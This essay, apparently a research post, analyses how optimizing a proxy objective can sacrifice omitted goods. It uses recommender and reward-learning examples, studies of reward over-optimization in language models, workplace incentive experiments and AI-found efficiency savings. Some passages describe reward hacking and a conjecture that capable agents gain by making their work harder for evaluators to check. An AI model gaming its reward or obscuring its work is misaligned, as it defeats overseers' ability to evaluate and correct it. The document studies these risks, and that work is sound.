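An extra dimension can restore slack, but it can also hide a loss. A city that seems to have no room for both more housing and more offices can build both on a park. If nobody listed the park among the city's goals, this looks like a gain with no loss. A strong optimizer would be better than people at finding neglected dimensions, and some of those dimensions would be omitted goods.

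### The recommender example in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender example shows both phases. Let A be ad revenue, B engagement quality, C content diversity and D community well-being. Utility is A + B + C + D, the proxy is A + B, and A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100.

Suppose the recommender starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), where utility is 12 and the squares sum to only 52. An efficient system leaves C and D alone as long as there is slack, so it can raise A and B to 5 each. Utility is then 20, the highest value the constraint allows, even though the proxy ignores C and D, half of what the designers care about.

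The proxy can still go higher, though, so a system that optimizes it completely starts to cut C and D.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 5, 5), start with slack | 2 | 12 |
| (1, 1, 7, 7), start on the frontier | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3) | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), end | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The trades get steadily worse. Around (5, 5, 5, 5), each unit of C or D that the system gives up yields about one unit of A or B. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it yields about a seventh of a unit. The final utility of 14.1 is still higher than the initial 12, because in this example more revenue can make up for lost well-being.

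If the recommender starts at (1, 1, 7, 7) instead, it is already on the frontier, and utility falls from 16 to 14.1 by the end. C and D fall from the first step, but utility first rises to 20 because the platform began with a lot of diversity and well-being and very little of anything else. Utility drops below 16 only after the system has passed (7, 7, 1, 1). So omitted goods begin to fall once the constraint binds, which can happen well before people are worse off overall.

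Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell report that every pair of proxy goods in their version eventually produces a net loss. This result depends on the starting point, which they imagine as a platform with high diversity and well-being. Every pair ends at a utility of 14.1, so people lose overall only if they started above that.

The example also limits how much value can be lost. Zero acts as a floor for C and D, because the square of a negative number is positive and would use up budget again. An arbitrarily large loss requires a much lower floor and a constraint under which further cuts keep freeing resources. Neth's example has such a constraint, since 2ʸ keeps shrinking as beauty y falls. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of 0, complete optimization would produce happiness of 4.32 instead of 4.25, and total value of about −95.7 instead of 4.25.

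### A geometric explanation

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the same rise and fall for systems that learn from rewards. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reinforcement learning system learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state of its environment.

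They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, usually in many dimensions. Time is the shared resource, because the frequencies always add up to the same total and a policy that spends more time in one state spends less in others.

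The total reward of a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and optimizing it means going as far as possible in that direction without leaving the polytope. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction through the interior also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a face, it must turn and follow the face in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and this direction may lower the true reward.

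A walk across a fenced field works the same way. Suppose the proxy rewards going east, while the true reward increases fastest 60 degrees north of east. Each meter east adds half a unit of true reward. The walker then meets a fence and can get farther east only by following it 60 degrees south of east. Each meter along the fence still adds half a unit to the proxy but takes away half a unit of true reward. If the true reward had increased fastest only 20 degrees north of east, walking along the fence would still have raised it, though slowly.

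The true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the direction the face points. Along the path of steepest ascent, each new face points closer to the proxy's direction, so this condition becomes easier to meet. Karwowski and colleagues use this to explain why more optimization makes a fall more likely.

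The recommender's boundary is curved, but the same reasoning applies. Its proxy gives the four goods weights of (1, 1, 0, 0) and utility gives them (1, 1, 1, 1), so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the boundary's outward normal is about 82 degrees from the proxy direction, and moving along the boundary to increase the proxy still raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), the angle is exactly 45 degrees and utility peaks. Beyond that point, the angle is smaller and utility falls. More generally, if utility is a weighted sum with positive weights, a proxy that keeps some of those weights and drops the rest is always less than 90 degrees from utility. Leaving goods out therefore does no harm in the interior and can reduce utility only at the boundary.

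### How often the true reward falls

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran many small simulations. The environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some with a cliff, as well as branching trees and random environments of up to 512 states. In each one, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. They trained policies on each proxy with increasing optimization pressure and recorded the true reward.

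In 19.3% of the 30,400 data points, the true reward was lower at maximum optimization pressure than at some lower pressure.

The 19.3% figure can't be used as an estimate for real objectives because it depends on how the experimenters drew and blended the rewards, and random blends differ from lists that omit something people value. It also counts drops of any size, including those that leave people better off than at the start, as in the recommender example with slack. The experiment does show that such drops are fairly common in simple environments even when nobody designs the proxy to fail, though far from inevitable.

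The obvious remedy is to stop training early, and Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to do so. The rule needs an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below a threshold proportional to the sine of that angle. Beyond this point, further training would lower at least one reward function within the permitted angle, and that function might be the true reward. Applied to the recommender with the correct angle of 45 degrees, the rule stops training at exactly (5, 5, 5, 5).

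In the simulations, the rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it must work for every reward function within the angle, and most of them would have kept rising. If the designers underestimate the angle, the rule can fail altogether. The rule is hard to apply outside a simulation because nobody knows the angle between a company's metrics and everything its users value.

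Karwowski and colleagues also propose training a system to do as well as possible under the worst reward function that the angle allows. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method. It estimates how often a policy visits each state, uses these estimates to construct a worst-case reward, and trains against that reward.

Even when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, the shape of the feasible set can turn that small error into a very bad choice. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state. The proxy adds a small reward for an intermediate step toward the goal. The agent maximizes this proxy by staying at the intermediate step forever, so it never reaches the goal.

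### Evidence from language models

Simulations with a few hundred states are weak evidence about modern AI, but later work has found similar patterns in language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that over-optimization appears consistently across training methods and model sizes. Repeatedly retraining the proxy on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

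In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much optimization a proxy can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement to compare pairs of answers, then trained much smaller proxy models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. In the main test, a language model produced up to 8,192 answers to each prompt, with more answers meaning stronger optimization. The proxy selected the answer it scored highest, and the large model then scored that answer.

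The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fit the smallest proxies almost equally well. If the square-root relationship held exactly, doubling the gain achieved with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should increase optimization only about as fast as the logarithm of their data. Increasing it faster risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

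This supports the general claim that a proxy is useful up to a point that depends on its quality. But the small proxies fail here for lack of information, because they were trained on too few comparisons. Their failure doesn't involve moving resources from one good to another.

In their paper on catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues prove a theorem they call Goldilocks' Law. They compare an agent that optimizes a proxy with one that acts without any information about its environment or what people want. Under their conditions, an agent that fully optimizes a proxy with too little information does catastrophically worse than the uninformed agent. But however little information designers can convey, some proxy optimized to a limited degree will do better than the uninformed agent, provided that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in value. The theorem proves that a good stopping point exists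 but doesn't show where it is.

Other experiments don't show the early improvement that Shovelain's picture predicts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while the true reward stayed near zero. The two were unrelated, so optimizing the proxy neither helped people nor harmed them much.

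*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues that identifies four ways the true reward can change as optimization increases: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. For example, a proxy that always reads too high by the same amount still ranks every answer correctly, so optimizing it harder does no harm. The recommender's true reward, by contrast, would fall immediately if it started at (5, 5, 5, 5). Weak optimization is therefore safer only if the proxy points in roughly the right direction and the world starts with slack, or at least with a generous supply of the omitted goods.

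### When the frontier moves

Shovelain allows that the frontier may change over time, but he expects the world to reach it and slide along it as long as the world approaches much faster than the frontier moves. In a comment, Jérémy Perret pointed to Drexler's work on growing resources and noted that everyone can have an interest in pushing the frontier outward.

Whether growth protects the omitted goods depends on how fast the limit grows compared with how fast the system can raise A and B. Suppose the recommender's limit of 100 grows by 7% a year, and the system starts at (1, 1, 5, 5). If it can raise A and B by at most half a unit each per year, it never reaches the limit, so it never has a reason to touch C and D. With the same growth rate, a system that can raise A and B by one unit each per year uses up the slack after about six years and cuts C and D to zero within another two and a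 half.

AI could move the frontier outward by inventing better technology, but it could also approach the frontier faster by planning better. Drexler's expectation of enormous growth therefore doesn't settle whether tradeoffs will bind, because the same abilities may let an optimizer use the new capacity as soon as it appears.

Once the optimizer has caught up, more growth doesn't stop it from cutting omitted goods, though it gains less on its proxy by doing so. The same thing happened when the limit rose in Neth's example. Cutting the last unit of both C and D raises the recommender's proxy by about 0.14 when the limit is 100, and by about 0.014 when it is 10,000.

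Even a small weight on the omitted goods changes this. Suppose the system counts each unit of C and D as worth a tenth of a unit of A or B. With the limit at 100, it ends with about 0.7 each of C and D, far below the original 5. With the limit at 10,000, it ends with about 7 of each. Raising the limit therefore helps the omitted goods, but it has to rise about fiftyfold to return them to 5. Wang and Huang's agent also gives the unchecked dimensions some weight, so it too can put more effort into them as its budget grows.

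### What could protect the omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that must keep every omitted good at its present level. If such a recommender starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), it stops at (5, 5, 5, 5). If the limit then rises to 400, it can raise A and B to about 13.2 while C and D stay at 5, so growth makes people better off. But the designers would have to protect many things that they haven't managed to list, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

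Pressures outside the objective can also protect omitted values. The post *Moloch* discusses whether an optimizer can succeed by doing extremely well on one dimension or needs a minimum on all of them. A politician who needs both a good appearance and some substance to win can't give up substance completely. Likewise, if users would abandon the recommender whenever diversity or well-being fell below 3, the system would stop at about (6.40, 6.40, 3, 3), with a utility of 18.8. This protection works only if users notice the decline and can leave. The post describes coffee growers whose pesticide makes their customers sick, and who lose business only if the customers find out.

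People could also correct the objective as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an efficient system can keep improving people's lives if its designers regularly update the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most for the resources it uses. The improvement is guaranteed only up to a point, and only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and leaves them able to change its objective.

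Strong optimizers may weaken this safeguard too. Wang and Huang conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by doing the work better. Beyond that level, a more capable agent could leave people worse off even though it has more resources. Their argument for the conjecture is only partial, and it assumes that evaluators catch less as agents become more capable.

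## Whether omitted goods are rivals, independents or by-products of the target

An optimizer, however strong, gains nothing by cutting a good whose resources it can't use for its target. In most of the examples so far, all the goods share one budget, but goods can be related in other ways. Two goods are rivals if producing more of one leaves fewer resources for the other, and independent if neither affects the other. An omitted good can also be a by-product of the target, rising when the target does.

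### Separate budgets

In Neth's example, happiness x and beauty y share one limit, 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Suppose instead that each has its own limit, 2ˣ ≤ 10 and 2ʸ ≤ 10. A system that maximizes happiness from (3, 3) can then raise it to at most about 3.32, even if it cuts beauty to zero. The exchange step in the proof of Theorem 1 fails because lowering beauty frees no resources for increasing happiness.

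This is consistent with the theorem, whose assumptions exclude separate budgets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require C to increase strictly in every attribute. Here, once happiness reaches its limit, small changes in beauty leave the world on the edge of the feasible set, so no continuous C that meets their requirement can describe that set.

Separate budgets remove the motive for cutting beauty, but a system indifferent to beauty could still destroy it by accident without lowering its own score. The efficient system described earlier would leave beauty at 3, because it changes an omitted good only when doing so helps its proxy.

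Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 describes what people gain if the omitted goods stay at their present levels. The proxy is people's own utility function with every omitted good fixed at its present level. As long as the omitted goods stay there, the proxy equals utility, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the example with separate budgets, the proxy is x + 3, and both it and total value rise from 6 to 6.32.

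The proposition is nearly true by definition, but it still requires designers to weigh the specified goods against one another correctly. A recommender that overvalued ad revenue relative to engagement quality could make people worse off without affecting diversity or well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered a system that someone forces to leave the omitted goods alone. If specified and omitted goods have separate budgets, an efficient system would leave the omitted ones alone without being forced. Whether a system must be forced therefore depends heavily on how often a specified good and an omitted one are independent. Economists have studied a version of that question in workplaces.

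### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who can measure only part of what a worker does. One example is a school that pays teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into tested skills and t₂ into untested ones, and earns p for each unit of t₁. The effort also has a personal cost, such as fatigue, worth c(t₁, t₂) in money. The teacher chooses both efforts to maximize p·t₁ − c. At the best choice, a small increase in t₁ raises cost and pay by the same amount. Because t₂ earns nothing, a small increase in it must leave the cost unchanged.

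When pay rises and t₁ changes, t₂ has to adjust so that its marginal cost stays at zero. Let c₁₂ be the rate at which t₁ raises the marginal cost of t₂, and c₂₂ the rate at which t₂ raises its own marginal cost. Then c₁₂·dt₁ + c₂₂·dt₂ = 0, which gives

dt₂/dt₁ = −c₁₂/c₂₂.

Since c₂₂ is positive, the sign of c₁₂ determines whether the unpaid effort rises or falls. If work on tested skills makes the other teaching more tiring, c₁₂ is positive and the unpaid effort falls. If it makes the other teaching easier, c₁₂ is negative and the unpaid effort rises.

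For example, let c = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂ − t₂, where k is c₁₂. The −t₂ term means that the teacher enjoys teaching untested skills enough to do some of it without pay. The table shows what happens when p rises from 1 to 2.

| k | Relation between the tasks | Paid effort t₁ | Unpaid effort t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rivals | 0.67 → 2 | 0.67 → 0 |
| 0 | Independent | 1 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| −0.5 | Each makes the other easier | 2 → 3.33 | 2 → 2.67 |

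The same raise wipes out the untested teaching in the first row and increases it by a third in the last.

The best rate of pay also depends on how the two tasks interact. If the scores measure effort without error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the rate at B₁ − B₂·c₁₂/c₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of another unit of each effort. If B₁ = 2 and B₂ = 1, the best rate is 1.5 when the tasks are rivals (c₁₂/c₂₂ = 0.5), 2 when they are independent (c₁₂/c₂₂ = 0) and 2.5 when each makes the other easier (c₁₂/c₂₂ = −0.5).

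For much of the paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the cost depends only on total attention, t₁ + t₂. The tasks then compete for attention as if they shared a single budget, and any pay for one draws all the attention away from the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home remodeling, where a customer can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for speed. The contractor still does some work, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point.

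They also suggest separating the tasks. If one teacher could teach basic skills and another higher-level thinking, a bonus for teaching basic skills wouldn't draw effort away from teaching higher-level thinking. Employers can sometimes redesign jobs this way to give tasks separate budgets of effort.

### Factories, schools and nursing homes

Field studies have found both rivalry and shared gains. The clearest case of rivalry comes from *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), in which Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered production bonuses worth about 40% of base pay to 126 workers who made clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in Fujian, China. The firms checked quality only lightly and couldn't trace a faulty item to the person who made it. The experimenters hired inspectors who secretly examined every item and recorded its maker.

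With the bonus, output rose by 16.2% on average and the defect rate by 72.4%. The number of sound items made per hour would still have risen if fewer than about 16% of items were defective before the bonus. But that count leaves out the harm faulty items do to buyers.

The averages combine two groups with very different results. Workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage raised output by 29.0%, and their defect rate rose by 97.0%. Those who already earned a piece rate, a payment for each item, raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. In the published version of the paper, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also find a significant loss of quality only among flat-wage workers.

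Hong and colleagues think the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their limits, while the flat-wage workers had plenty of room to produce more. On Shovelain's picture, in which goods improve together until they reach the frontier, the flat-wage workers should have been better able to raise output without sacrificing quality, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can explain this, because a worker who dislikes extra effort puts less into the unpaid task as soon as pay for the other one rises, long before reaching any physical limit.

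The result for piece-rate workers is weak evidence that quantity and quality were independent for them. Across the experiment, a 1% increase in hourly output came with a 1.87% increase in the defect rate. At that rate, a 3.7% increase in output would come with a rise of about 7% in the defect rate, which may have been too small to detect.

Whether anyone can see the omitted good also seems to matter. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the same factories, in which managers could observe the quality of the work and bonuses for quantity didn't reduce it. They also describe a study in which a journal paid academic referees to report on time. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

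Paying teachers for test scores had a very different effect in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (*Teacher Performance Pay*, 2011) randomly assigned 300 rural government primary schools to three equal groups. In one group, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own students' improvement in math and language. In another, all the teachers at a school earned the same bonus, based on the school's average improvement. The third group had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

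After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in math than students in the comparison schools, and 0.17 higher in language. The average of the two gains would move a median student up about 9 percentile points. Students in the bonus schools also scored higher in subjects that earned teachers no bonus, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies.

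To find out why, Muralidharan and Sundararaman estimated how much of the improvement in the unpaid subjects came from the improvement in math and language. Once they allowed for this, being in a bonus school made almost no difference to scores in these subjects. They conclude that the teachers did nothing different in science and social studies, and that students learned more in both as a by-product of getting better at math and especially at reading. The only hint of rivalry is that, after the same adjustment, second-year science scores were 0.054 standard deviations lower in the bonus schools, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

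The teachers also had a lot of room to work harder. An earlier national study had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and fewer than half teaching. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but the teachers who came to school taught more. So it's hard to say what would have happened to subjects the bonus didn't reward if the teachers had already been working as hard as they could.

The tests also couldn't measure everything critics of test-based pay worry about. Students in the bonus schools improved about as much on questions that put a familiar idea in an unfamiliar form as on textbook exercises, which makes it less likely that their teachers had merely drilled them. But a similar scheme in Kenya raised scores only while it lasted, and the economists who evaluated it suspected that teachers had neglected lasting learning to work on short-term scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman,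 who discuss the Kenyan scheme, point out that the gains from almost all educational programs seem to fade once the programs end.

A third case, from nursing homes in the United States, involves published scores instead of bonuses. In 2002, the federal government began publishing some measures of each home's quality. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the published dimensions and worsened on the unpublished ones. She found no evidence that the homes had reduced the resources they devoted to quality, which suggests that they had moved resources from unpublished dimensions to published ones.

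A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows how the comparison works. Inspectors check each home on about 190 points, only some of which correspond to the published measures, and issue a citation for any that falls below the minimum standard. Because the policy began in six pilot states, Lu could compare changes in both kinds of citation there with changes in states the policy had not yet reached. Her sample had 5,434 homes, 1,035 of them nonprofits. The nonprofits shifted quality toward the published dimensions just as the for-profit homes did, so a desire for profit can't be the whole explanation.

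Lu warns that such a shift may be good for residents if the published dimensions matter most to their health. Some published scores may also improve without any improvement in care. The homes supply much of the data themselves, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites recent findings that they substantially underreport at least some problems. This is less of a concern for citations by outside inspectors.

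Newer research suggests that nursing homes have room to improve several things at once. According to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, homes improve substantially on several important dimensions in response to an inspection, then drop nearly all of these improvements as soon as it ends. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, find that homes slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same pattern.

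If the homes Lu studied had similar room, they could have improved the published dimensions without neglecting the others. They were limited by how much money and effort they were willing to spend. This makes the evidence harder to apply to AI. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, C limits what is possible, whereas the cost in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model reflects what a worker would rather avoid. A machine that doesn't tire lacks one of the main reasons people neglect unpaid tasks. It could still face a similar choice if it had limited computation for a job, as Wang and Huang's agent does.

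### Whether independence survives a stronger optimizer

A by-product of the target can become its rival even if the target keeps helping it in the same way. Suppose a school with a six-hour day maximizes r, the hours it spends on reading. It also spends s hours on science, and students learn science at a rate of √(r·s) because reading helps them understand it. At first the school spends one hour on reading and two on science and wastes the other three, so science learning is 1.41. Using the wasted hours for reading raises r to 4 and science learning to 2.83. Any further reading time has to come out of science time. Science learning falls to 2.24 with five hours of reading and one of science, and to zero with six hours of reading.

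The schools in Andhra Pradesh may have been near the start of such a path. Teachers there had time to spare, and their bonus was only about 3% of salary, compared with about 40% of base pay in the factory. The stronger incentive might explain why the factory workers sacrificed quality, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

In the school example, reading helps students learn science but science lessons don't improve their reading, so a system that optimizes only for reading has no reason to keep science lessons. An omitted good is safer if it helps produce the target, as workers' health helps a factory's output. Even then, the system has a reason to provide only as much of it as the target requires, and that reason disappears once a better substitute is available, as happened with horses when cars replaced them.

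Independent goods can become rivals if the optimizer learns to convert the resources behind one into resources for the other. In the earlier example, happiness and beauty each have a budget of 10. Beauty uses 1 unit of its budget even at zero, so reducing it to zero frees the other 9. Suppose converting them requires a machine that takes 1 unit from the happiness budget.

If 10% of the converted resources are usable, the system would get back only 0.9 units for the 1 it spends, so it leaves beauty alone. If 20% are usable, it gets back 1.8, and the happiness budget grows from 10 to 10.8. Happiness rises from 3.32 to 3.43, beauty falls from 3 to zero, and total value falls from 6.32 to 3.43. The system starts converting when the usable share passes one-ninth, or about 11%. Once the machine exists, the two budgets function as a single budget, and the exchange step applies again.

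Bostrom's wheat field and chess program are independent in this way only until solar panels become cheap enough to justify replacing the wheat with panels that power the program. A strong optimizer is likely to improve the technology that makes such conversions worthwhile.

Very few goods would stay independent of the target if an optimizer could easily enough convert the resources they use. Even a choir needs a heated hall and food for its singers. This supports the view that competition is the default, at least for an optimizer near the physical limit. But converting some goods would free far more resources than converting others. The text of every poem ever published would fit on a few disks, so a small fine for deleting it or a slight preference for keeping it could outweigh the value of the storage. Sparing a large forest would mean giving up far more resources, including land and sunlight.

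People can also make conversion harder. A company that wants a farmer's field for solar panels normally has to buy or rent it, which may cost more than the electricity is worth. Employers similarly use rules to limit outside work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these rules should be tightest when employers can't measure performance well. Such rules keep budgets separate only if the optimizer can't easily evade them or have them changed.

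## How much room the world has for improvement on every side

Specified and omitted goods that share a budget needn't conflict while there is slack, so whether they do depends largely on how much slack the world has. Nobody has measured this for the world as a whole, but economists have measured something close to it by comparing businesses that make the same products.

### Unequal output from equal inputs

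A business's total factor productivity (TFP) is how much it produces from a given combination of labor, machinery and materials. In *What Determines Productivity?*, Chad Syverson (2010) estimates that in the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of TFP makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. The ratio is about 2.3 in an industry one standard deviation above that average, and about 1.6 in an industry one standard deviation below it. In China and India, the average ratio is over 5.

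The more productive plant shows what is possible with those inputs. If the other plant could copy its methods, it could produce the same output with about 52% of its present inputs, freeing the other 48% for anything else people want. The less productive plant therefore appears to be well inside the feasible set.

Gaps between firms in output per hour of work are usually larger than gaps in total factor productivity (TFP). Conversable Economist's *The Dispersion of High- and Low-Productivity Firms Within an Industry* (2019) gives the example of the computer industry, where a firm at the 75th percentile is 400% more productive than one at the 25th. But output per hour counts only labor as an input, so a firm with better machines scores higher even if it uses them no better than its rivals do. TFP is therefore a better measure of how much room firms have to improve.

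As a rough estimate from the TFP figures, the median plant in the average American industry would produce about 38% more if it matched the plant at the 90th percentile, assuming the spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. An economy growing at 3.5% a year, Drexler's figure for global growth, takes between nine and ten years to grow that much. This estimate includes only the gains available from methods already in use. The best plants may also be far from the frontier, and comparing plants doesn't measure that distance.

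### An experiment in Indian textile plants

Such comparisons also can't show that a less productive plant could adopt a better one's methods. Economists tested this in a randomized experiment at large textile firms in India. Consultants diagnosed management problems at 20 plants, then helped 14 of them carry out the recommendations. The other six served as a comparison group.

According to Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, the plants that got the extra help cut quality defects by about a third and inventory by about a sixth, and their output rose 9.4% on average. Productivity rose 16.6% and annual profit rose about $325,000. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at market rates, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months.

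Quality improved in India, unlike in the Chinese factories that Hong and colleagues studied, probably because the consultants introduced better ways of working, such as daily quality meetings, instead of a bonus for quantity. The Indian result shows that several goods can improve together when someone is trying to improve all of them, but it is weaker evidence about goods that nobody is trying to improve.

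The experimenters also asked why the firms had not already made such profitable changes. They concluded that the firms mainly lacked information about better methods. Badly managed firms had also survived competition because better-managed rivals had too little managerial time to expand.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, went back to the firms nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, as managers left and directors ran short of time, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few to other firms. Much of this slack seems to have lasted because managers were busy and knowledge moved slowly. Neither would preserve it for long if an AI system could study and advise every plant at once.

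According to Innovation Growth Lab, the plants had also cut their workforce by a quarter by the time of the follow-up, raising the number of looms per employee by 26.7%. Whether anyone lost out depends on what the workers who left did next, which a productivity figure doesn't measure.

### Reserves that look like waste

Economists calculate total factor productivity (TFP) as a residual, the part of output that measured inputs can't explain. Syverson calls it in some ways a "measure of our ignorance." Some apparent slack may therefore be the effect of an input that nobody recorded.

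Differences in workers' skills explain part of the productivity gap between firms, but leave most of it unexplained. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, accounted for workers' schooling, experience and wages in eight Danish industries. This lowered the ratio of productivity between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles from 3.27 to 2.68, which removes about a sixth of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

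Correcting for prices is unlikely to eliminate the productivity gaps. Researchers usually measure output by revenue, so a firm that can charge high prices because it has few competitors looks more productive than it is. But Syverson reports that the gaps are even wider in studies that count physical output, because efficient producers tend to charge less.

Change also uses resources. A plant that has just bought machines may need months to train people to use them, and during that time it looks inefficient even if it is doing everything right. The standard method of calculating TFP assumes that such adjustment costs don't exist. But these costs can't fully explain the productivity gaps between plants, because the gaps last too long to come only from brief disruptions. Syverson cites estimates that a plant keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next, so a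 plant 20% above average this year would typically be 12% to 16% above it next year. Lasting differences in unmeasured inputs would also produce this pattern.

Reserves are harder to deal with because they can look like waste until something goes wrong. Suppose a textile plant spends $10,000 a year on storing spare yarn. Each year there is a 4% chance that deliveries stop, in which case the spare yarn prevents a $500,000 loss. The reserve is worth an average of $20,000 a year, twice what the plant spends on it. But in 24 years out of 25, a plant without the reserve makes $10,000 more, and anyone comparing the two in those years would conclude that the plant with the reserve had slack.

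An optimizer whose proxy was this year's most likely profit would get rid of the yarn. It would then be trading an omitted good, the plant's ability to survive a bad year, for a specified one. Getting rid of the yarn is therefore a move along the frontier, even though it looked like an improvement on every side.

The Indian plants may have cut both waste and useful reserves when they reduced their inventories. A plant that makes fewer defective items and keeps better track of its stock needs less of it, so part of the reduction was probably a real saving. If some of the stock they cut had protected them against late deliveries, the loss would show up only when deliveries were late. If reserves make up a larger share of measured slack, a strong optimizer would start to do harm sooner.

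### Savings that AI has found

AI systems are already finding improvements where engineers had looked hard for them. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes one such system, which uses language models to write programs and automatic tests to score them. The best programs become the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that the rule recovers "stranded resources" on machines that have run out of one resource but have others to spare. For example, a machine with full memory and idle processors can't take another job, but a different mix of jobs might have used both. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and Google had used it for more than a year by May 2025. Google gets more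 work from the same machines, and no other user has to give anything up.

*Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes another way to pack jobs more tightly. Its algorithm, LAVA, predicts how long each job will last and revises the prediction as the job runs. Tighter packing can leave some machines empty. Depending on the operator's objective, these machines can be kept as a reserve against failures or used to run more work.

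AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and it sped up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%. This reduced total training time by only 1%, which implies that the calculation had taken up about 5% of the total. Even an instantaneous version would have saved no more than that 5%. A large gain in one component can therefore mean a small gain for the whole system, and further progress has to come from other components.

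A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger savings in some other areas. The logistics company FM Logistic improved the efficiency of its routes by 10.4% over solutions it had already heavily optimized, saving more than 15,000 kilometers of travel a year. A change to Google's Spanner database let it write 20% less data to storage for the same amount of data users asked it to write. AlphaEvolve's ideas for compiling programs reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

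No one evidently loses from these savings, and they show that even carefully engineered systems could still be improved. But they all come from tasks that a computer can score. *AlphaEvolve* is suited to areas where people can measure progress clearly, and *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) applies the same general approach to similar problems, such as scheduling database transactions and renting cheap cloud computers without missing deadlines. A test that measured only speed would not detect whether a faster schedule had made a system harder to repair.

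Google's engineers added two safeguards. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still gave correct answers, which made correctness part of the objective. The scheduling rule is short, readable code, so people could inspect and debug it and look for side effects that the tests had missed. Both safeguards become harder to provide when the task is to run a hospital or a town.

### How long the slack would last

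As optimizers improve, they can find slack faster. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied internal data at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

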